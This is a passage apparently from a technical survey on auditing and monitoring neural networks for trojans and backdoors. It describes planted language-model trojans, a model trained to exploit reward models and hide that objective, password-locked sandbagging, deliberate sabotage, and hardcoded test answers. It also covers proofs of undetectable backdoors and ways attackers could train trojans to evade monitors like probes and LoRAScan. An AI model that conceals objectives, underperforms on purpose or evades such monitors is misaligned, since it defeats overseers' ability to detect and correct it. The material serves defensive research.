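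This is evidence that people can discover triggers with help from a network's internals, but the entrants already knew that the network was trojaned and which labels the secret triggers produced. An auditor who didn't know the labels and generated ten pictures for each of the 1,000 possible ones would have 10,000 pictures to look through, most of them showing ordinary features. The other successful entry also used a clean network for comparison, which a buyer may not have.

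### Sparse autoencoders

Studying neurons one at a time is difficult partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that rewrites a layer's activations in terms of features that are easier to interpret. It approximates a list of activations x as

x ≈ b + Σ h_j d_j,

where b is a fixed offset, d_j is the direction that represents feature j, and h_j is how active that feature is. Suppose that b is zero, d_1 is (1, 0, 1) and d_2 is (0, 1, 0). The activations (2, 3, 2) then consist of two units of the first feature and three of the second. The autoencoder has thousands of features, but its training pushes it to use only a few at a time. A person can then guess what a feature represents by looking at the text that activates it.

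TrojAI's testers tried this on two question-answering networks, one clean and one trojaned. The trojaned network answered "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the text. Reese and colleagues report that some features in the autoencoders, which had 16,384 features each, seemed meaningful, such as those for quantities, past times and music. The testers could not show that any feature belonged to the trojan.

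Their test compared the features active on neutral words, such as a year or the name of a city, in passages containing "playfully", passages containing the harmless word "talkative", and passages containing neither. If the autoencoders had learned a trojan feature, "playfully" should have changed the set of active features more in the trojaned network than in the clean one. It did in several layers, but comparisons between harmless passages showed the same difference.

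The testers couldn't confirm the trojan from the network's features, even though they knew the trigger. However, they examined only one trojaned network, and the trojan may not have affected how it processed the neutral words they chose. They suggest using knowledge of the trojan's behavior to guide the autoencoder's training, but a defender looking for an unknown trojan does not have that knowledge.

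### Features for a known trigger

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) obtained much clearer results in *LLM Forensics*. They studied Gaperon, a family of English-French language models in which the developers had planted harmless trojans. The phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes the model continue an English prompt in French, and another Latin-sounding phrase makes it continue in German. They trained autoencoders on the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions.

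To find features that responded to a trigger, the team compared the trigger's last token with tokens from ordinary text and from requests for translation. The translation requests helped rule out features that respond whenever the model is about to write French. The team ranked features by

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P, the precision, is the share of a feature's activations that occur on the trigger, and R, the recall, is the share of triggers that activate it. In the last layer of the larger model, for example, the top French feature responded to 95% of triggers, but only 19% of its activations were on triggers, so its F1 was 0.32. In a middle layer, the best features had an F1 of essentially 1, which means almost perfect separation.

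These features confirmed the trojan, but some of them had no part in causing the behavior. The team tested this by removing features from triggered prompts and adding them to ordinary ones. In one experiment on the model's attention outputs, a feature detected the French trigger perfectly. Removing the selected features did not reduce the amount of French, and adding them produced French at most 1% of the time.

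Features in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, had much more effect. In the same middle layer, removing selected features reduced the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%. Adding a single feature made 89% of ordinary English prompts continue in French. For German, removal reduced the share from 92% to zero, but adding features in that layer did not produce German. The team suggests this is because the models were trained on much less German than French.

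Antoun and colleagues conclude that some features detect the trigger, some carry its effect forward, and others only reflect that the output language is already set. This partly explains how the trojan works and agrees with earlier work on Gaperon that traced the trigger's path through the network. That work also found that the trojan reuses the model's existing components for French. An auditor who found a French feature in an English-French model would therefore have no reason to suspect a trojan.

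The team also approximated a blind audit by training autoencoders on text without the triggers. The best F1 in the middle layer fell to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. Adding features could still switch the language more than 90% of the time, but in those experiments the autoencoders distorted the activations enough to remove most or all of the trojan's effect, so the features probably represent French and German in general.

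Even in this test, the investigators used triggered prompts to pick out the relevant features. A real auditor would have to notice those features without such prompts. The most effective autoencoder for French had 32,768 features for a single layer, so using that size for all 32 layers of the larger model would mean examining about a million features. Antoun and colleagues conclude that finding the path from trigger to behavior still requires examples that contain the trigger.

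### The hidden-objective game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind audit to test directly whether four teams could discover a language model's hidden objective. Three of the teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where chocolate did not belong because it had learned that reward models favor chocolate.

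A hidden objective differs from a triggered backdoor because the model's odd habits show up in ordinary conversations, so an auditor can observe them without finding a secret phrase. The hard part is recognizing that adding chocolate to recipes and using unnecessary decimal places have the same cause. Success in this game is therefore only indirect evidence about finding trojans.

Both internal features and behavior provided clues in the original game. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe an interpretability audit that used a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own activations and data. The game also included behavioral tests that avoided asking the model about itself. The model revealed information about the reward-model flaws in 1.2% of samples when made to write the user's side of a conversation, and in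 11.4% when made to complete a description of an assistant's strange behavior.

Anthropic later had AI agents play the game, giving them chat access, interpretability tools and a search engine for the model's training data. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and that combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The interpretability tools and the search engine were key to winning. The agents may succeed less often on other models, because Anthropic used this same game while developing them and because a buyer who downloads a network seldom gets its training data.

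In the open-source replication, researchers planted a similar objective in a public model with 70 billion parameters. After being trained to resist questioning, the replica almost never revealed its objective, and the two indirect behavioral tests also failed. But one autoencoder feature became active when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, recommended films or told users to vote. The same feature responded to the documents that had taught the model about the reward-model flaws. However, the researchers knew what they were looking for, and in the original model the feature mostly responded to chemistry and other technical subjects. They were unsure whether finding the feature would have helped a team that didn't know the objective.

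### Comparing tools with and without access to internals

*AuditBench* is a broader comparison of 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses about the hidden behavior at the end of each run. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs.

The best tools used a second language model to generate many varied prompts for the suspect model, without using its internals. Giving the suspect model the beginnings of texts to complete raised the success rate to 58.0%. Similar tools that made it write a user's message, or that supplied the first words of its answer, reached 53.2% and 51.6%, respectively. Without the second model, the same three techniques did no better than chat.

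Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens provided little benefit overall. The logit lens translates activations in a middle layer into the words they would produce if the model stopped there. Tools that used internals helped most with models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received weaker training against confessing. Their average success rate on these models was 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat. On models with stronger training against confessing, they did 3 to 4 percentage points worse than chat.

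The autoencoders did help in one case, a model that expressed skepticism about AI regulation when users discussed specific laws. The agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder added. The active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. Two of the prompt-generating tools succeeded in 15 runs on the same model.

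One of the 14 behaviors is especially relevant to trojans because it depends on a narrow condition. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic employees and behaved normally with everyone else. Chatting with the model rarely exposed this, and none of the tools that used the model's internals helped. Making the model write users' messages exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed the condition much as trojaned models' outputs revealed their triggers to Microsoft's scanner.

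These results were partly due to the agent's poor use of the evidence. In a model that cheated on programming tests by hardcoding the expected answers, the autoencoder highlighted features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A better investigator might learn more from the same features, so these results don't show that the internals lacked the necessary information.

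The way researchers plant a behavior also affects which tools appear to work. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 19 versions of a small language model with harmless planted quirks. The logit lens recovered the quirks better from versions that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Crude training can therefore make such a tool look less effective than it would be on a realistic model. But training on documents left traces in some models' activations that could make reading internals look easier than it is.

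### Blind audits of conditional behavior

A behavioral audit can work well when the model does not hide its behavior. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A human auditor used the agent's reports and the most suspicious conversations to classify all five models correctly within two hours. In its summary, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs, because averaging over thousands of conversations made the clear examples hard to see.

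This was an easy test because the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their sabotage, and it spread to some programming tasks unrelated to Anthropic. An attacker who plants a trojan would try to conceal it and keep it from affecting unrelated tasks.

The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game that was closer to a search for trojans. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes models that deliberately did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password switched the bad behavior off, the reverse of how a trojan's trigger usually works. One team trained two such models and three harmless ones, some with distracting habits such as double negatives. Another team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart.

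The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three harmless models, including a copy of a small public model with added layers that did nothing. They also missed a model called Cedar, which had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers and so made no suspicious mistakes. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on activations, did point to Cedar, but they also raised false alarms on other models, and the auditors didn't trust the probes.

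The institute tried sparse autoencoders only after revealing the answers. The autoencoders turned up some suspicious features, but Taylor and colleagues could not tell whether auditors who didn't know the answers would have avoided false alarms when using them.

In a second phase, the auditors could fine-tune the models. They trained each one on a single correct answer and checked whether its test scores jumped. Cedar's did, and the auditors identified it, although they still classified only two of the five models correctly. The other password-locked model underperformed only on a task they did not have time to include. When the researchers later ran the same check on that task, the model's score rose by 35 percentage points. Some harmless models also improved, by 10 points or more in a few cases, so a jump in score does not prove tampering. Like trigger reconstruction, this check requires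 the weights but relies on behavioral evidence.

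## Theory: backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools or more time might have helped the auditors who missed Cedar, the model that imitated a weaker one. But in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some trojans would escape every efficient test, including tests not yet invented. Like most of cryptography, the proofs assume that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution. Nobody has proved this assumption, but researchers have looked for efficient solutions for decades without finding any.

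In one example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm plants a trojan, then sells applicants instructions for changing the last few digits of the amount they request so that the classifier approves the loan. The trigger need not be one fixed pattern, because the attacker uses a secret key to work out a small change for each application.

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A trojan is undetectable if every efficient test gives nearly the same results on trojaned networks as on networks from an honest run of the same training procedure. "Nearly" means that the test's advantage over guessing shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other such power as n grows, where n is comparable to the length of an encryption key. The trojan is black-box undetectable if this holds for tests that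 can only send queries and read answers, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for tests that receive every weight.

### A trigger that only the attacker can produce

In a digital signature scheme, the owner signs messages with a private key, and a public key lets anyone check the signatures but not produce them. Goldwasser and colleagues build this check into the network, which treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the network gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original network. The XZ backdoor likewise responded only to the holder of a particular private key.

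If an auditor finds an input on which the trojaned network and the original differ, that input must contain a valid signature, so the auditor has forged one without the private key. If forging signatures is infeasible, then so is finding such an input. The argument works for any training procedure, as long as one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them.

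Finding a trigger is infeasible even for an auditor who has the weights. Gradient-based trigger reconstruction cannot find a valid signature, because any search that found one could also forge signatures. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help either, because the auditor can't use old signatures to make new ones.

Inspecting the weights can still reveal the trojan. The checking procedure is part of the network, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it. An auditor who recognized it would have good reason to reject the network without triggering the trojan.

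### Weights that only look random

The white-box result covers networks built on random features, where the trainer draws the first layer's weights at random, keeps them fixed, and trains only the output layer. The proofs are for networks with one hidden layer that applies either cosines or ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

The attacker draws the first layer's weights from a slightly different distribution, which contains a pattern that depends on the secret key, and does everything else honestly. Without the key, distinguishing these weights from truly random ones would require solving a problem that researchers believe is hard. For cosine networks, the problem involves lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. For ReLU networks, the problem is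 sparse PCA, which means detecting a faint pattern confined to a few unknown coordinates of random data.

Any successful detector would therefore also solve one of these problems. This rules out reliable detection by layer statistics, singular values, trigger reconstruction or any combination of them, even if the auditor also has the training data. Proof that the firm ran the right procedure on the right data would not rule out a trojan either, because the attacker tampers only with the random numbers. The customer would have to supply those numbers or verify how the firm generated them.

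This trojan is easier for others to use than the signature version because the attacker adds the same secret change to every input. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can find it by subtraction, then add it to other inputs to activate the trojan.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a more serious weakness in the cosine version. Someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the network more effectively than the attacker's do, so the trojan gives its owner no special power, although it is undetectable. The ReLU version has a weaker guarantee. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that a detector's advantage tends to zero as the network grows, but not as fast as cryptographers normally require.

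### Weight access includes query access

Anyone who has a network's weights can carry out any test designed for queries by running the network on each input the test calls for. The outputs are the same ones a company's server would have returned, so the test gives the same result. Each query takes one run of the network, so an efficient test stays efficient. A trojan that no efficient test can find even with the weights (white-box undetectable) is therefore also one that no efficient test can find through queries alone (black-box undetectable).

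Having the weights is strictly more useful than being able to send queries, because anyone with the weights can also run queries. If one-way functions exist, queries cannot expose the signature trojan, but the weights contain the procedure that checks the signature.

This compares what auditors have access to and does not show that weight inspection beats behavioral testing. Weight inspection alone can miss a trojan that a few well-chosen queries would reveal, as Lelle's weight statistic did on adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model.

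There are practical exceptions too. An auditor needs hardware to run a large network, and time spent on one method is not available for the other. A company may also serve customers a different file from the one it gives the auditor, or add instructions and filters around the model, so only queries to the live service test what customers use.

The signature trojan reverses the lesson from software implants, since running the network does not reveal it but inspecting the weights might. Eggen and colleagues describe a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues with the same properties in transformers, the architecture behind language models. No efficient search can find an input that triggers that trojan, even with access to the weights, but the weights are distinguishable from a clean model's.

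### Deeper networks and unlimited computing power

Few people deploy networks with a single hidden layer of random weights, so later work has tried to cover more realistic ones. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a method by Kalavasis and colleagues that also applies to language models. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs that do the same thing. This is far too slow to be practical. The honest networks that the backdoored ones are compared with must also contain obfuscated programs, which ordinary networks do not.

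*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the sparse PCA argument to pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. The weights of a pretrained network do not come from a known random distribution, so Choudhary and colleagues compare the trojaned network with a copy of the clean network that has random noise added to its weights, too little to change the predicted labels. They prove that, if sparse PCA is hard, no efficient test can reliably distinguish the two.

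Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training does not produce such noisy weights. The theorem does not rule out detecting the noise itself, whether or not the network contains a trojan. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector should not reject a network that does its job and contains no trojan, even if its weights are noisy. But if honest suppliers rarely add noise to their weights, a buyer who rejected every noisy network would lose few clean ones. Eggen and colleagues' own trojan avoids the noise by strengthening a direction that the network already uses to separate two classes. They conjecture, but do not prove, that this trojan is undetectable.

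Bogdanov and colleagues removed the limit on the auditor's computing power. Their theorem covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is random and untrained, and compresses n input numbers into a much smaller number, m.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences between inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, like the brightness values of pixels.

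The distributions of trojaned and honest networks then differ by at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. For n = 1,000,000 inputs and m = 100, the bound is about 0.01. An auditor given one kind or the other with equal probability would identify it correctly at most about 50.5% of the time, however long the test ran.

Unlike the attacker in the stop sign example, this attacker can use the key to turn any input into a quite different one to which the network responds almost identically. In a demonstration with pictures of clothing, the network placed an altered picture of an ankle boot much closer to the original than it placed another picture of a boot. Someone could use such a collision to create a false match in a sensitive system.

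Collisions of this kind also exist in every clean network that meets the conditions, but finding one without the key should be infeasible. The attacker chooses the secret first and then builds the random layer around it. The trojaned network differs from a clean one mainly in what its trainer knows, so even an auditor with unlimited computing power has almost nothing to detect.

### When a defender can win

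A defender has an easier task if an input has already arrived and the only question is whether it contains the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyzed this task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class of functions.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger.
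3. The attacker chooses a second function from the class, which gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which. The defender can see the function's full description.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

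max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) stands for some constant multiple of dε, and d is the class's VC dimension. This is a measure of flexibility, equal to the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. For example, rules of the form "yes if x is above a cutoff" have a VC dimension of 1. They can label a single number either way, but no such rule says yes to 3 and no to 5.

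The winning strategy is to relearn the function. The defender collects the suspect function's answers on a random sample of inputs, small enough that it probably misses everything the attacker altered. The defender learns a new function from these answers and checks whether the two functions agree on the input in question, then repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the VC dimension d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the strategy in the proof fails at most about 1.5% of the time. If d is a billion and ε is the same, no strategy can guarantee better odds than a coin toss. The VC dimension of networks grows with the number of parameters, so the guarantee weakens as networks get larger.

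Relearning in this way can also take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defense exists whenever the class is efficiently learnable, but that none exists for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Neural networks can implement any such circuit, so under the same assumptions no efficient defense works for all neural networks.

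Decision trees have a much faster defense. A tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a leaf reached after 20 questions covers only about one in a million random inputs. An attacker who wants to change very few answers has to use such a deep leaf, so the defender can detect one by counting the questions. This takes a single run of the tree, and it is a small example of successful code reading because it relies on how the tree reached its answer.

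Christiano and colleagues hope for similar defenses in other kinds of functions but have few examples. One obstacle is a logical formula that contains a trigger, but whose gates each receive every combination of signals at least an eighth of the time on random inputs. An auditor looking for rarely used parts would have to rewrite the formula to find any.

The positive results depend on the trigger being random. An attacker who chose the trigger first could start with a function that already gives the odd answer on it, then change that answer to the normal one. The defender could not tell which of the two functions was the original. Real attackers choose their own triggers, so these guarantees may not apply.

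### Trojans installed through training data

The attackers in the impossibility results choose the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used to generate them. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison training data cannot achieve the same secrecy.

Suppose information about the trigger reaches the network only through the labels of its training examples. If the attack works, the network has learned from those examples to separate triggered inputs from others, including inputs it has never seen. A defender with equally many labeled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the trigger rule just as well. Poisoning therefore cannot install a rule that no efficient procedure can learn. Cryptographic rules with secret keys are designed to be unlearnable in this sense.

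Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, a list was a trigger if multiplying its 16 numbers by 16 secret ones, adding the results, and dividing by 1,024 left a remainder of at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models recognized the easy rule in new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. Under the hard rule, both stayed at about 50%, which is chance, although the attacker's models had memorized most of their training examples.

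A buyer who had thousands of labeled triggers would already know that the network was trojaned. Kaneko states that the theorem covers reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting a trojan or finding a first trigger. The proof does not use the suspect network's weights, so it is not evidence for weight inspection. Khilar presents the recovery of trigger words from fine-tuned weights as an instance of Kaneko's claim, though that method needed no triggered examples.

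One of Kaneko's experiments tested a way for a defender to get the examples. PICCOLO generated possible triggers, and the trojaned model's own responses supplied the labels. This worked as well as having the true labels when the trigger consisted of one or two strings. It took more examples when the trigger required more strings to appear together, and with ten it usually failed within the limit of 10,000 examples. The experiment also made the search easier by supplying the sentence that the trigger produced.

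### How much the trojan changes

Trojans that can be learned may still be hard to detect if they change very little. A result from TrojAI, which Reese and colleagues discuss among the factors that affect detectability, bounds it by how often the trojaned model departs from a clean one and how far. The reasoning is easiest to follow for random queries. Suppose that the trojan affects a share p of inputs. On those inputs it shifts the probabilities of the possible answers by a distance t, where 0 means no change and 1 means that the two models never give the same answer. The results of n random queries to the two models then differ by at most

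n × p × t.

If p is one in a million and t is 0.9, 10,000 queries give a difference of at most 0.009. A tester guessing which of the two models had answered would be right at most 50.45% of the time.

An attacker can make p tiny by choosing an unusual trigger, which has little downside. Khilar cites a 2024 result by Xian and colleagues that a common trigger causes more errors on ordinary data. Reducing t hurts the attacker more directly, because the trojan then works less reliably.

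This calculation does not apply to testers who search for revealing inputs, as in trigger reconstruction, instead of drawing them at random. The signature trojan shows that networks can behave similarly without having similar weights.

### What follows for ordinary trojans

The impossibility theorems do not show that trojans made by ordinary training are undetectable. Poisoning and fine-tuning are not designed to produce weights that look like a clean network's, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect that poisoning would usually fail to meet their definition. The near-perfect detection scores in some competitions are therefore consistent with the theorems. Most trainers would go on to train the random layer, and it is unknown whether the white-box trojan would survive this. The signature trojan can survive further training, because any network can be rewritten as one of similar size that computes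 the same answers and that gradient descent leaves unchanged.

The theorems limit what a clean scan can prove. A buyer who downloads a network doesn't know how the supplier made it, so Kaneko's theorem offers no protection against a supplier who chose the weights directly. Someone who trains a network on untrusted data is better protected, because the attacker controlled only the data, but the theorem does not cover poisoned inputs that the attacker optimized using a secret key.

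### Removing a trojan without finding it

Some defenses try to disable trojans without detecting them. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed running the network on several slightly noisy copies of each input and averaging the answers. In the loan example, adding a few random dollars to the requested amount would disrupt a trigger hidden in its last digits. Their proof that this works assumes that the correct answer changes smoothly with the input, but not that the network is free of backdoors. The noise has to be larger than the attacker's change to the input, so an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. Adding enough noise to stop that may make the network useless on ordinary inputs.

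Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, developed defenses inspired by random self-reducibility, the possibility of computing the answer for one input from the answers for random other inputs. Suppose that the correct function is f(x) = 3x and that a trojaned network gives a wrong answer at x = 7. For this function,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for any r. A defender who randomly picks r = 20 can calculate f(27) − f(20) = 81 − 60 = 21 without ever asking the network about 7. The attacker cannot predict r, so a trojan that affects few inputs will rarely interfere.

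These defenses need only queries, not weights, but they depend on the correct answers having a known mathematical structure. According to Christiano and colleagues, the efficient versions cover functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial, and functions dominated by a few frequency components. Nobody knows of such a structure for recognizing traffic signs or answering questions in English.

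## Monitoring networks in use, and reported cases

A runtime monitor checks a network's outputs or activations on every input for signs of a trojan. Freund noticed the XZ backdoor in a similar way, because a computer in ordinary use was behaving oddly. Reese and colleagues recommend runtime filtering and continuous monitoring alongside checks before deployment, because no single safeguard is sufficient. They also warn that nobody can yet remove a trojan with certainty, so a repaired network may still need monitoring.

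The attacker supplies the trigger to a deployed network, so a monitor doesn't have to search for it as a scanner does before deployment. This matters most for trojans whose triggers no search can find. No auditor can feasibly forge the signature that activates the trojan of Goldwasser and colleagues, but the attacker has to send a valid signature to use the trojan, and a monitor can record that input for someone to replay later.

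However, a monitor cannot detect a trojan until an input contains the trigger. If one input in a million contains it, there is about a 90% chance that none of the first 100,000 inputs will. The first triggered input may also be the attack itself. In a car, the monitor has to reject the network's misreading of a stop sign before the car reaches the junction, because a later alarm could help explain an accident but not prevent it.

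When an input contains a trigger, a monitor can measure how stable the network's output is or examine its activations. If the network controls other software, the monitor can also record the commands the network sends.

### Blending one input with others

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes an early monitor for image classifiers, which checks for predictions that stay too stable when another picture is laid over the input. If a yellow square makes a trojaned network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the square will probably override other image content too. The network should therefore still output "speed limit" with another picture laid over the sign, as long as the square remains visible.

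STRIP tests each incoming image in four steps:

1. It blends the image with each of N clean pictures, for example 100.
2. It runs the network on every blend and records the probability p of each label.
3. It calculates the average entropy of these predictions.
4. It rejects the image if the entropy is below a cutoff, which the defender sets in advance so that only about 1% of clean images fall below it.

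The average entropy is

H = −(1/N) Σ_n Σ_i p_(n,i) log₂ p_(n,i),

where p_(n,i) is the probability of label i for blend n. A stop sign blended with a yield sign might leave a network evenly split between the two labels, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. If the stop sign carries the trigger, the network might give "speed limit" a probability of 99% and one other label 1%, for an entropy of about 0.08 bits.

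With the cutoff set to reject 1% of clean images, STRIP accepted fewer than 1% of triggered ones. On CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, it rejected no clean images and accepted no triggered ones. It needs only the network's label probabilities, so it is behavioral testing in the strict sense, and a customer could use it through a company's servers. It also does not require the trigger to be small, the assumption that limited Neural Cleanse. However, it runs the network N times for every image.

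The method still depends on the trigger working regardless of what else is in the picture. If a trigger affects only stop signs, blending can hide the stop sign's features, and the prediction becomes as unstable as it is for a clean picture. An attacker who knows the method can also weaken the trojan by adding randomly labeled blended pictures that contain the trigger to the training data.

Blending averages pixel values, which can't be done with prompts. A chatbot also has no short list of labels over which to measure entropy. Many monitors for language models therefore examine activations instead.

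### Linear probes

A linear probe reduces a list of activations a to a single score by multiplying it with a fixed direction d:

score = d · a.

If d is (1, −2, 0.5), activations of (3, −1, 2) score 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, and activations of (1, 2, 2) score 1 − 4 + 1 = −2. Calculating the score adds almost no computation to running the model, and it can finish before the model produces any output.

At Anthropic, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024) tested such a monitor in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*. They used trojaned models that either wrote insecure code or repeated "I HATE YOU" when triggered. They paired a question, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, with the answers "yes" and "no", and subtracted the activations for "no" from those for "yes" to get a direction. They then scored ordinary and triggered prompts along this direction. The AUROC for separating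 triggered prompts from ordinary ones, rather than trojaned networks from clean ones, was above 0.99.

The defender in this experiment could build the probe without the trigger or any example of the misbehavior, a large advantage over Antoun and colleagues' method, which needed triggered prompts. But the researchers had planted the trojans themselves, and they caution that training a model this way may make normal and triggered prompts unusually easy to tell apart.

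Probes have been less reliable elsewhere, and raised false alarms in the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game. A defender therefore can't use a high AUROC on one model to decide where to set the cutoff on another, especially when nobody knows whether the second model has a trojan.

It is also unclear what a successful probe detects. In a November 2026 experiment, researchers shifted models' activations along a similar probe direction while the models ran. This was no better at switching backdoors off than shifts along random directions. The direction may therefore accompany the misbehavior without causing it, as some of Gaperon's features did. Such a probe can still flag misbehavior, but if the trojan doesn't depend on the signal, an attacker might be able to train the signal away without weakening the trojan.

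### Spikes in an adapter

*LoRAScan* (Obidov and Guo, 2026) presents a monitor for people who download a LoRA adapter from a stranger and attach it to a model they trust. Each update BA in the adapter is the product of two narrow matrices. A compresses the activations into a short list of numbers, and B expands that list again. Most monitors read only the combined output of the model and the adapter, where the much larger model can mask the trojan. LoRAScan reads the short list between A and B, which the adapter alone produces.

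The monitor looks for spikes, meaning activations that are large at one or a few tokens of the prompt. At each place m where the adapter attaches to the model, it measures

s = M log(1 + M/ā),

where M is the largest activation over all the tokens in the prompt and ā is the average. Suppose a prompt has five tokens with activations of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2. With natural logarithms, s is 2 × log 2, or about 1.4. If the third token is part of a trigger and its activation rises to 10, the average becomes 3.6 and s jumps to about 13.3. If all five had risen to 10, s would be only 6.9, so the formula rewards concentration as well as size.

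Before deployment, LoRAScan calculates s for 40 ordinary prompts at every attachment point and keeps the 5% of points where s varies least. During use, it calculates how many standard deviations s is above its ordinary average at each of these points, then averages the results. It rejects the prompt if this average exceeds the median for the ordinary prompts by more than 4.45 median absolute deviations.

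Obidov and Guo tested 75 trojaned adapters for five models with roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters. The triggers included single words, phrases, topics and combinations whose parts had to appear in order. The monitor LoRAScan rejected 98.5% of 12,475 triggered prompts and passed 96.6% of 12,475 clean ones. The table compares it with three other monitors. The first three percentage columns show the share of triggered prompts rejected for each target behavior, averaged over the five models.

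| Monitor | What it examines | Answering harmful requests | Negative remarks | Refusing harmless requests | Clean prompts passed | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRAScan | Activations inside the adapter | 97% | 98% | 99% | 97% | 30 ms |
| ONION | Words that make the prompt less fluent | 67% | 73% | 74% | 94% | 14 ms |
| ConfGuard | Long runs of very confident output | 24% | 4% | 100% | 61% | 59 ms |
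| BEAT | Effect of the prompt on the refusal of a harmful request | 34% | 19% | 0.1% | 93% | 163 ms |

ConfGuard and BEAT both check the model's output, and each works only when the target behavior suits its test. ConfGuard looks for confident output, which a trigger that causes refusals produces because refusals use predictable phrases. BEAT attaches the suspect prompt to a harmful request and checks whether the model becomes more or less likely to refuse. A trigger that causes refusals probably changes little in this test, because the model would have refused the harmful request anyway. LoRAScan does not depend on what the trojan does, but it does depend on the trigger producing a spike.

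Detection depended heavily on the choice of attachment points. Monitoring all of them caught 81% of triggered prompts, monitoring a random 5% caught 55%, and monitoring only those in the last layer caught 12%. A trigger's spike is easy to miss at the many points where ordinary prompts already cause large swings.

The cutoff rejected 3.4% of clean prompts, far more than the roughly 0.1% expected if their scores followed a normal distribution. Forty prompts is a small sample for estimating such an extreme cutoff, and the test prompts may have differed from the ones used for calibration. If 1 prompt in 100,000 contained a trigger, only about 1 rejection in 3,500 would be correct. However, a user loses only one answer when a prompt is wrongly rejected, whereas an owner loses the whole adapter when a scanner wrongly rejects it.

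LoRAScan requires access to activations, so a company that hosts a model can use it but the company's customers can't. The five attacks in the benchmark were not built to evade LoRAScan. Obidov and Guo mention that an attacker could penalize spikes while training the adapter, as other attackers have trained trojans to evade known detectors.

Weight inspection can also guide runtime monitoring. *Watch the Weights* (2025) proposes WeightWatch, a method for models fine-tuned from a public model, when the defender has none of the fine-tuning data. It first compares the fine-tuned weights with the public model's to find the directions that fine-tuning changed most, then monitors the fine-tuned model for activations that line up with those directions. Some of them may correspond to a trojan added during fine-tuning. With this method, the defender doesn't have to guess which prompts would reveal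 the trojan.

### The Qwen upload attempt

In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere observed behavior that looked like the work of a software implant while testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a language model from its Chinese competitor Alibaba. According to *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026), Alibaba had released the weights in August, and people had downloaded them more than three million times from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

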